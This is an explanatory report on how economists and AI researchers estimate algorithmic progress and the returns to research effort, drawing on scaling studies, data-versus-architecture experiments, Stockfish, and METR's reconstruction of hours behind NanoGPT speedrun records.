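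Measuring progress against a fixed old design creates a related problem, because the result depends on which design is chosen. Suppose developers build ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs of matching performance grows by about 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so growth by that comparison is zero. Anyone who gives an annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to say which algorithm it is relative to, and at what scale.

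The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that new algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. To find out how wrong this is, researchers would need to measure how much models improve at several fixed levels of compute, from small to large.

This evidence doesn't show that research has to slow down when compute growth does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing and those algorithms were rewarded. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do. The historical record can't show how many such algorithms remain to be found, because few well-funded teams have looked for them.

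### Better data

The standard method counts all progress not due to compute as algorithmic, including gains from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for most of the gains in recent years. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. The main difference is that Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset with a lot of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, often written by other models, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

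Millidge compares this to giving an exam to two equally gifted children, one of whom has prepared for it since birth. The prepared child does much better on the exam, but not necessarily on anything else. Likewise, Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3. If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress in algorithms is really a closer match between the training data and the tests.

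Millidge admitted that he was relying mainly on experience, and proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data, always with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a very similar experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on any one text would favour models trained on similar text.

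Over the six years, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. Replacing both the oldest recipe and the oldest data with the newest raised efficiency about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year. If the two gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because separate effects for model and data explain 88% of the variation in scores. But when measured in compute, the gains overlap considerably, much like those from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

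This is good evidence for Millidge's view at small scale, but it may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so developers must choose their training text carefully, while large ones can absorb much more text of mixed quality. Better model designs have often mattered most because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't show that benefit. The choice of benchmarks also matters. One of the newer datasets, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 dataset on these general-knowledge questions.

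Ho sees a reason to think data also matters at the frontier. Capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that. However, some studies tried to leave out models trained on synthetic data (text written by other models) and still found very fast progress.

Data can also make a model look more efficient than it is, when the compute used to produce the data isn't counted. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The standard method would count this as roughly a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but that leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which DistilBERT depended on.

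Similarly, developers pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write questions and worked answers. In 2025, Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Improvements from this data appear in A, but a count of researchers leaves out the people who wrote it. A forecaster who divides growth in A by growth in research staff will therefore overstate the returns to research.

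Choosing better text from the web is also the part of AI research that most resembles mining. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Patel and Han describe this selection as using up a finite stock. Once developers have found the best pages, better filters can add little. Developers might get around the limit with synthetic data or newly written material, just as shale drilling opened up new oil, but Patel and Han didn't test either.

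### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals e raised to the average loss per token, where a token is the word or piece of a word that the model predicts at each step. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

How to measure AI progress became a policy question in late 2026. On November 30, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling and is now at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published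 Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, and it stays useful for longer than a benchmark on which models soon score nearly 100%. That is why so many studies of algorithmic progress rely on loss. But perplexity depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 3 and 2, and their perplexities are about 20 and 7.4. Companies would therefore have to agree on a common unit, such as loss per character, as well as on the text.

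Choosing the text is harder. A developer can lower perplexity on a known text by training on similar material, without making the model better at other things. A secret text would make this more difficult, but models whose training data happened to resemble it would still score better.

Even with a well-chosen text, perplexity would reveal little about post-training. Kaplan warned that limits based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A study that measured progress only by perplexity could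 miss that gain entirely.

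## Measuring research effort and estimating its returns

To calculate r, forecasters also need the growth rate of research effort, which combines researchers, experiment compute and AI labour (AI systems that write code, run experiments or analyse results). Nobody can add researchers to chips directly, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

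growth in effort = sum over inputs of (share of spending × growth of the input)

Suppose a company spends $60 million on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers. If its experiment compute grows by 10% and its research staff by 5%, effort grows by 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5%, or 8%.

These weights make sense if the company spends its money where it brings the most progress. If an extra dollar brought more progress when spent on compute than on staff, the company would hire fewer people and rent more chips until an extra dollar brought the same progress either way. At that point, 1% more experiment compute costs $600,000 and 1% more staff costs $400,000, so the extra compute contributes 1.5 times as much. If managers misjudge what they need, the spending shares reflect only their beliefs about how much compute and staff contribute.

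Growth in effort also equals growth in total research spending minus growth in the prices of the inputs. But AI companies publish little about their spending, and no standard price index suits a budget in which computing gets cheaper every year while salaries don't.

### Staff, chips and AI labour

Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Tadepalli uses a rate of 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, based on OpenAI's staff count and an estimate for AI laboratories as a group. These figures cover all employees, so if companies have hired salespeople faster than scientists, research labour has grown more slowly and r is higher than it appears.

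In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. Chinese companies seem to divide theirs similarly. To estimate how fast research compute is growing, forecasters can use the growth of the total stock of AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) combine the two inputs, weighting compute at about two-thirds and staff at one-third. These weights fit an earlier estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Compute grows by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85, so effort grows by about 1.15 log points, or 3.2-fold.

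This leaves out AI labour, which was probably negligible until companies began using coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is. If AI labour had averaged 5% of research spending over those months, it would have added about 0.23 log points to growth in effort, compared with about 0.55 from staff and experiments combined. So estimates of r that use recent progress but count only people will become less and less reliable.

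### Research that companies get for free

AI companies also use work they don't pay for, such as academic papers, open-source software and methods published by rivals. For example, OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers had described in a public paper. Weighting research inputs by their share of spending gives this unpaid-for work a weight of zero.

*Estimating Idea Production* describes the choice of input as one of the main obstacles to measuring returns. For chess programs, the input could be the number of people working on the best engines or the number studying game-playing programs of any kind. In a young field, the narrower count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

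The same choice makes a large difference for AI. Staff at the leading laboratories more than double every year, growing by 0.86 log points, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23%, or 0.21 log points. Tadepalli's central rate of progress is 0.92 log points a year. Dividing this by staff growth gives an r of 1.07 for the leading laboratories and 4.4 for the whole sector.

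The true figure probably lies between these two, because the laboratories do a lot of the research themselves and also borrow a lot from outside. If inside and outside research mattered equally, effort would grow by about 0.53 log points and r would be 1.7. There is no good evidence for equal weights, so the example only shows that leaving out slow-growing outside research makes returns look lower than they are.

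### Can researchers stand in for experiments?

Spending shares work well for small changes, but estimating what a thousand times as much labour would achieve with the same chips also requires knowing how well labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above one, labour and compute are substitutes, and companies can make up for a shortage of either. If it is below one, they are complements, and whichever is scarce increasingly limits progress. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

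Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips that each company probably used. Their basic equation is:

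log(research compute per researcher) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

This treats all research compute alike. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version whose input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That version adds the size of the company's training runs to the equation.

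| Sample | σ with research compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give opposite answers about whether compute can replace labour. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more compute that pay became a smaller share of their costs. In the basic version, this means that compute replaced labour. In the other version, a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. In theory σ can't be negative, but this version's estimate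 of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither answer is secure. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the basic estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one. If total research compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the basic equation shouldn't change σ, but σ falls to about zero.

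The version with near-frontier experiments relies on the strong assumption that research compute was one-third of training compute for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The 90% figure for OpenAI implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio doesn't bias the estimate if the true ratio is constant, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error. But assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, so the estimate near zero reflects how headcounts changed with prices and training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

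Other evidence is mixed. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. But small experiments can miss improvements that depend on scale, such as the Transformer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

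Even modest complementarity puts a limit on what labour can do alone. In the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with the number of chips fixed, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most:

(weight of compute)^(−σ/(1−σ))

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and unlimited AI labour speeds up progress about 30-fold, which corresponds to a compute weight of one half. Raising the weight to two-thirds lowers the limit to about 8-fold. Keeping the weight at one half but reducing σ to 0.5 lowers it to 2-fold. The formula allows anything from a large acceleration to almost none, depending on σ and the compute weight, and nobody has measured either well.

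### If experiments were the only input

Whitfill and colleagues go further in their model of time horizons and make experiment compute, without labour, the only input in the growth equation. They do this partly because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. Compute grows so quickly that efficiency growth becomes steady within months, so they can use the shortcut of dividing growth rates to estimate r. They assume that experiment compute grows as fast as training compute. Dividing their growth rate for algorithms, 1.27 log points a year, by their growth rate for compute, 1.50, gives an r of 0.85.

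In this model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, the model projects that AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. The 2033 projection now looks too slow, because by November 2026 METR's measure of the horizon was doubling about 1.8 times as fast as it had between 2019 and 2025. For the model to be right, growth in compute would have had to speed up by the same factor.

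An appendix adds human researchers, making effort a weighted average of labour and compute, as in the method that uses spending shares. If both inputs grow at the same rate, the forecasts stay the same. This is convenient for forecasting, but the record then can't be used to tell which input produced the progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of model families doesn't support their model over others.

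The economists' data have a similar weakness. *Estimating Idea Production* reanalyses Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, where the number of researchers and productivity rose almost in step, so 66 years of data contain only about as much information as three independent observations. *Estimating Idea Production* couldn't reject the possibility that research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). AI staff, chips and efficiency have also grown roughly exponentially, so dividing one growth rate by another would give the same r even if the chosen input had contributed nothing.

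### A range of possible returns

The grid below divides three rates of progress by two rates of effort growth. The rates of progress are 1.5-fold a year, which is about what the retraining experiments found at small scale; threefold, which is close to the usual estimate for pretraining; and tenfold, which is Ho's best guess for training as a whole. In log points, these are 0.41, 1.10 and 2.30.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort grows like staff (0.86) | r if effort grows like chips (1.19) |
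|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3-fold a year | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| 10-fold a year | 2.68 | 1.93 |

The combined measure of effort, at 1.15 log points, gives nearly the same results as chips alone. Going from the lowest to the highest rate of progress multiplies r by 5.7, while switching from chips to staff multiplies it by only 1.4. At threefold progress, however, r is above one if effort is measured by staff and below one if it is measured by chips.

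The grid doesn't include every value of r that published growth rates can produce. With staff as the input, r is about 0.1 if progress includes only the gain that helps equally at every scale, which was 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. If effort grows as slowly as staff across the whole sector, tenfold progress implies an r of 11. Few people would defend either extreme.

Dividing growth rates also works only if efficiency is growing at a steady rate. In a field like P, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort and r is one. With a constant staff, efficiency keeps rising while yearly effort doesn't grow, so the shortcut gives infinite returns. If the staff doubles after ten constant years, yearly effort rises by 100%, but cumulative effort rises only from 10 units to 12 over the next year. Efficiency therefore rises by 20%, and the shortcut gives an r of about 0.26 (ln 1.2 / ln 2).

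### The chess estimate

Computer chess has unusually good data, so *Estimating Idea Production* didn't have to rely on the shortcut. It studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that developers update often. For each update, it converted the gain in Elo points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, with about 99 points equal to one doubling of computing time. It measured effort by the number of tests per day on the project's testing platform. The data include about 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

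They then fitted the growth equation directly, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps. The duplication exponent λ was 0.39, so doubling the number of tests run at once speeds up progress by only about 31%. The difficulty exponent β was 0.48, so when efficiency doubles, the same testing effort produces about 72% of the previous percentage growth. Together these give an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

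The shortcut would have given an r of 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by only 23%. With an r of 0.83, testing growth of 23% would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster, apparently because it was still in an early phase when the existing level of testing was enough to bring quick gains.

The evidence that testing affected progress at all is fairly good (p = 0.004), but causation could run the other way if developers tested more when they had promising ideas. Stockfish also made a large jump in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Even so, Epoch AI puts more weight on chess than on its other cases, because the others have so little data. A chess engine is a much narrower product than a language model, and its developers don't need a huge training run to find out whether a change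 works.

### Estimates from other software

The same paper estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) and linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints). It uses only one average rate of progress for each field and measures effort by the number of people who had published relevant papers. It starts with a very wide range of possible values for r and narrows it using that single rate.

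The median estimates are all above one, from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for SAT solvers. But a single observation can't show whether the equation fits. The rate of progress for SAT solvers is especially rough because it combines a statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the rule that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. The paper's vision figures concern the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures concern how much experience a system needs. Neither directly measures how many AI workers a given number of chips can run.

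Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated r from these results and a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r is around four. But nearly half the classes of algorithms hardly improved at all, which would put their returns close to zero. After allowing for kinds of progress not covered by their data, Eth and Davidson judged r to be between one and four, but this range is not a statistical interval.

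In Forethought's later model of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2. Tadepalli lists this alongside other published estimates, giving its basis as computer vision and its range as 0.4 to 3.6.

### Estimates for language models

According to Tadepalli's list, Ho and Whitfill estimate an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The language model estimate is one of the few whose entire range is above one. Language models are closer to today's AI systems than chess or vision, but growing compute may have caused some of their measured progress. When Ho and Whitfill include compute as an input, they get a much lower figure.

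Cunningham and colleagues use simple arithmetic to estimate an r of about one. They take a threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency and assume that staff and experiment compute also triple each year. Because both inputs grow at the same rate, their shares of spending don't affect the result. They leave out AI labour because, they argue, it mattered little in the period their progress figure covers. But if staff only doubles each year, the low end of the data they cite, and makes up a third of spending, r rises to about 1.14.

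Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 starts from a weighted average of four rates of progress. The inference rate, 1.17 log points a year, gets half the weight. The other three rates get one-sixth each: 0.99 for pretraining, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for language model improvements that help equally at every scale. The average is 0.92, which Tadepalli divides by staff growth of 0.86.

The inference figure is the most relevant of the four, but it comes from a few open models over about a year and a half, while the staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022. The weights are also judgement calls. Without the 0.09, the average rises to 1.08 and r to 1.26. With inference alone, r is 1.36.

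| Estimate | Central r | Range | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production*, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors of papers |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors of papers |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors of papers |
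| *Estimating Idea Production*, linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors of papers |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1–4 | Mostly numbers of researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Not given in Tadepalli's list |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Not given in Tadepalli's list |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Not given in Tadepalli's list |
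| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | None | Staff and experiment compute |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and those for the other four fields in *Estimating Idea Production* are 90% intervals.

Many of these estimates are close to one, but they aren't independent. *Estimating Idea Production*, Eth and Davidson, and Tadepalli all use the finding that efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. Both Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. use the 2024 estimate of pretraining progress. An error in either would affect several rows of the table. The intervals also leave out most of the uncertainty about which inputs to count.

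### Adjusting the raw figures

Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r because training efficiency leaves out two kinds of progress. The first is gains from post-training and from running models faster, which multiply the gains from pretraining. They think including these gains could raise r by up to a factor of two. The second is new abilities, which they think could plausibly double r again.

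Gains from post-training are real, but a forecaster who counts them as progress should also count the researchers who produced them as effort. A count of computer vision authors leaves these researchers out, so combining it with post-training progress makes the estimate of r too high. Staff counts at AI companies include them, so they are safer to combine with a measure of progress that covers all of training.

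The largest downward adjustment is for hardware growth. In the past, researchers could run more experiments every year because they had more chips, so part of the progress that forecasters credit to people would disappear if the number of chips stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill's inputs, in which efficiency grows by 1.10 log points a year, show how large the effect could be.

| How the forecaster treats experiment compute | Calculation | Returns |
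|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and counts only staff | 1.10 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Counts its growth as part of effort | 1.10 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Counts it, then asks what labour adds when compute is fixed | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.32 |

The last row follows from labour's weight of one-third. With compute fixed, doubling labour raises combined effort by only 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This assumes σ is exactly one. The reduction is smaller if labour can easily replace experiments. If the two are strong complements, the return to labour eventually falls to almost nothing.

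Eth and Davidson make a milder adjustment, lowering their range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. They argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms also had this effect during the period the historical data covers, so the measured r already includes it, and a forecaster who adds it again would count it twice.

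Their other arguments are stronger because they concern things that might change. AI researchers could catch more mistakes before running an experiment, stop failing experiments early and get more out of each result. They might also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. But human researchers may have found the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing as it became available. With a fixed number of chips there would be no new scales to explore, so returns could fall faster than the historical figures suggest.

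## The NanoGPT speedrun: returns to human effort on one fixed task

Most of the estimates above come from periods when AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from new discoveries rather than more chips. The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem because the hardware is fixed. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, so any fall in training time is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

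### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

*modded-nanogpt* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) requires a loss of 3.28 or less (a perplexity of about 27) on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of text. Because results vary by chance, they must repeat the run often enough to show that the average loss meets the target. The starting point was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained in 45 minutes.

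| Date | Record time | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimiser (record 3) |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A new software library for attention, the step in which a model relates words to each other (record 12) |
| January 2025 | 3.14 minutes | Lower-precision arithmetic in the last layer (record 19) |
| April 2026 | 81 seconds | 63 further records, mostly small |
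| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | A lookup table of common phrases |

The first model needed 10 billion tokens of text to reach the target, but by early 2025 contestants' models needed only 0.73 billion. Training time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of text 14-fold, so nearly all of the gain in speed came from learning more from each token.

The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and some observers thought progress had ended. Over the next three months, it fell by another 20%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) was written by the contestant who made most of those improvements, a hobbyist who had been studying language models outside work for six months. The record therefore probably stalled because too few people were trying, not because ideas had run out. A graph of the record over time would look the same in either case, which is why estimates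 of effort matter.

By mid-2026 small steps had brought the time down to 67.6 seconds, and then one large package of changes cut it to 39.9. On October 28, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a run of 6.7 seconds. Brunborg used the CPUs beside the H100s, which had until then been mostly idle CPUs, to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from books such as *Moby-Dick*, the hints lower the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, but most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes. The time saving is real, but part of it comes from consulting far more text instead of learning more from the same text.

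### Counting the hours

Nobody tracked how long contestants worked. In July 2026, METR tried to reconstruct the time spent on the first 82 records so that it could compare AI agents with humans on the same task.

METR first interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the records between them. They remembered spending about 142 hours on six of those records, which together cut the time by 9.8%. That is about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One contestant spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and the only one that worked was a new form of attention that cut the time by 3.1%.

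METR then used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate from the code changes, discussion and timing logs how long one experienced engineer would have needed to get from the previous record to each submission. The estimates averaged 13 hours per submission and 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the model's total was about 37% below what the contestants remembered, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, which raised the 10 hours per 1% to about 16.

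The corrected total is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Because the correction factor is calibrated on only six records, it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours. Even the upper figure may be too low, because one of the two contestants mentioned roughly 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year that METR didn't count.

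METR left out the cost of computing because it was small. The two contestants each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This makes the speedrun a cleaner test of human effort than research at AI companies, where experiments take up much of the budget.

### Two phases

The first $50,000 of labour cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three, or roughly $200 for each 1% reduction. After record 19, each further 1% cost about $2,500. These percentages compound, so the 57% reduction between records 19 and 82 equals about 84 successive cuts of 1%. At $2,500 each, those cuts would cost $210,000, close to the $200,000 METR estimates for that phase.

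Within the second phase, the effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed. In METR's growth equation with λ set to one, doubling the speed multiplies that effort by 2^β. A 1% gain took about as much effort when training took 1.5 minutes as when it took three, so 2^β is about one and β is about zero, as in field Q. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

The same totals allow a much less favourable reading. Between records 19 and 82, cumulative spending rose fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, while speed rose about 2.3-fold. If speed follows a power law in cumulative spending, r is ln 2.3 / ln 5, or about 0.5.

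The two readings share the same start and end points but assume different paths between them.

| | Constant cost (β = 0) | Power law (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 1% gain after $50,000 of spending | $2,500 | About $1,000 |
| Cost of a 1% gain after $250,000 of spending | $2,500 | About $5,000 |
| Record after another $250,000 | 30 seconds | 57 seconds |

Under the power law, the effort needed for a 1% gain should have risen fivefold during the second phase. A rise that large would be hard to miss, and the two contestants told METR that the effort needed had been stable. Constant effort per 1% gain therefore fits this phase better than the power law does.

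The judge could easily have missed a smaller rise. With the β of 0.48 that *Estimating Idea Production* found for chess, the effort needed for a 1% gain would have risen by only about half, and the judge's estimates of hours are too rough to rule that out. For one record, a contestant remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the judge, looking at a fairly small patch, estimated about seven. METR also gave the judge fixed examples to go by, from half an hour for changing a single number to 35 hours or more for a new invention, so two patches of the same kind will tend to get similar estimates even if the later one followed many more failures.

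The contestants described two effects that roughly cancelled out: good ideas were becoming harder to find, but their tools and intuition were improving. The task may therefore have been getting harder even though the hours needed for each 1% improvement stayed constant. Newcomers without that experience might need more hours for each 1% than their predecessors did.

### Research that the contestants didn't do

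The power-law calculation also has a weakness, because it counts effort only from May 2024, after researchers elsewhere had spent years developing the methods that contestants used. Including that earlier work makes the later effort a smaller share of the total, which raises r.

| Earlier research left out of the count | Rise in cumulative effort after record 19 | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 0.5 |
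| $100,000 | 2.3-fold | 1.0 |
| $500,000 | 1.4-fold | 2.7 |
| $10 million | 1.02-fold | 43 |

Nobody knows which row is right, or how much of the world's earlier research was relevant to this task, so the speedrun can't give a trustworthy value of r for cumulative effort. The figure of 0.5 is best read as the result of assuming that the work began with the contest.

METR's $2,500 doesn't depend on the starting date, because it compares additional spending with additional progress. But it leaves out the cost of new research that contestants borrowed along the way. For example, one record set after January 2025 uses a better method, taken from a published paper, for carrying out a step in Muon. Counting the hours behind such papers would raise the cost of each 1% improvement. It would change β only if contestants' reliance on outside work changed over time.

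Outside research matters most for the jump from $200 to $2,500 in the cost of a 1% gain. Between the middle of the first phase and the middle of the second, this cost rose about twelvefold while speed rose about sixfold, which at face value gives a β of about 1.4. But the early gains were cheap mainly because they relied on other people's work. In November 2024, for instance, a contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a library that the developers of the PyTorch software had just released. METR's total includes the contestant's hours but not the developers'.

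### What looks like depletion and what looks like invention

In April 2026, METR sorted the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. The gains, multiplied together, roughly equal the 31-fold speedup that contestants had achieved by then.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Doublings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | 2.7 | FlashAttention 3, a faster way of computing attention |
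| Adapted, with substantial changes | 3.0-fold | 1.6 | Shortcuts between layers, borrowed from another type of network |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold | 0.7 | Muon |

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention. Among the later ones, a third were.

The imported ideas resemble oil fields in that the largest were found early. Records 2 to 19 cut the time by about 14% each on average, and the next 63 by about 1.3% each. METR estimates that an average record cost about $2,800 in the first phase and $3,200 in the second, so contestants paid nearly the same for improvements about a tenth as large. A fishery may be a closer comparison, because contestants were using up a stock of known techniques that nobody had yet tried on this task, and other researchers keep adding to that stock. Contestants had used most of what was available by January 2025, and since then they have also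 been able to use whatever the rest of the field publishes.

After that the finds stopped shrinking, which depletion doesn't predict. Some were also original. Record 62, which cut the time by about 5%, combined a 2017 method of storing word information compactly with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek to give the model a table of token pairs. The package that brought the record to 39.9 seconds included a much larger table covering longer sequences, and Brunborg's hints use longer sequences too. The resemblance suggests that one find led to others, as in recombination, though the later contestants may have had the idea independently.

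These last two steps also show how poorly a stable rate predicts what comes next. Until April 2026, no record after the nineteenth had cut the time by more than 8%. At $2,500 for each 1%, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 would have cost about $445,000 in labour, or over 2,800 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work, and more than METR's total for the first 82 records. Nobody has published an estimate of how many hours Brunborg spent or how much AI tools contributed, but unless the effort was enormous, each 1% gain suddenly took far less labour.

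METR's July estimates also suggest that an invented idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one, roughly 16 hours compared with two. This figure is partly circular, because METR told the judge that inventions had probably taken a long time. In the interviews, by contrast, the three records that drew on outside papers took more work, about 17 hours per 1% compared with about 13 for the other three. Six records are too few to show which pattern is right, and all six come from the second phase, when the easiest imports had already been used.

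METR's sorting of ideas by depth is similarly uncertain, since it rests on one researcher's judgement, aided by an AI model. By this measure, shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster and deeper ones only about 1.5 times faster, which multiply to the total 31-fold speedup. The measure counts only an idea's effect on the speedrun. Muon cut the record time by about 21%, less than FlexAttention did, but developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

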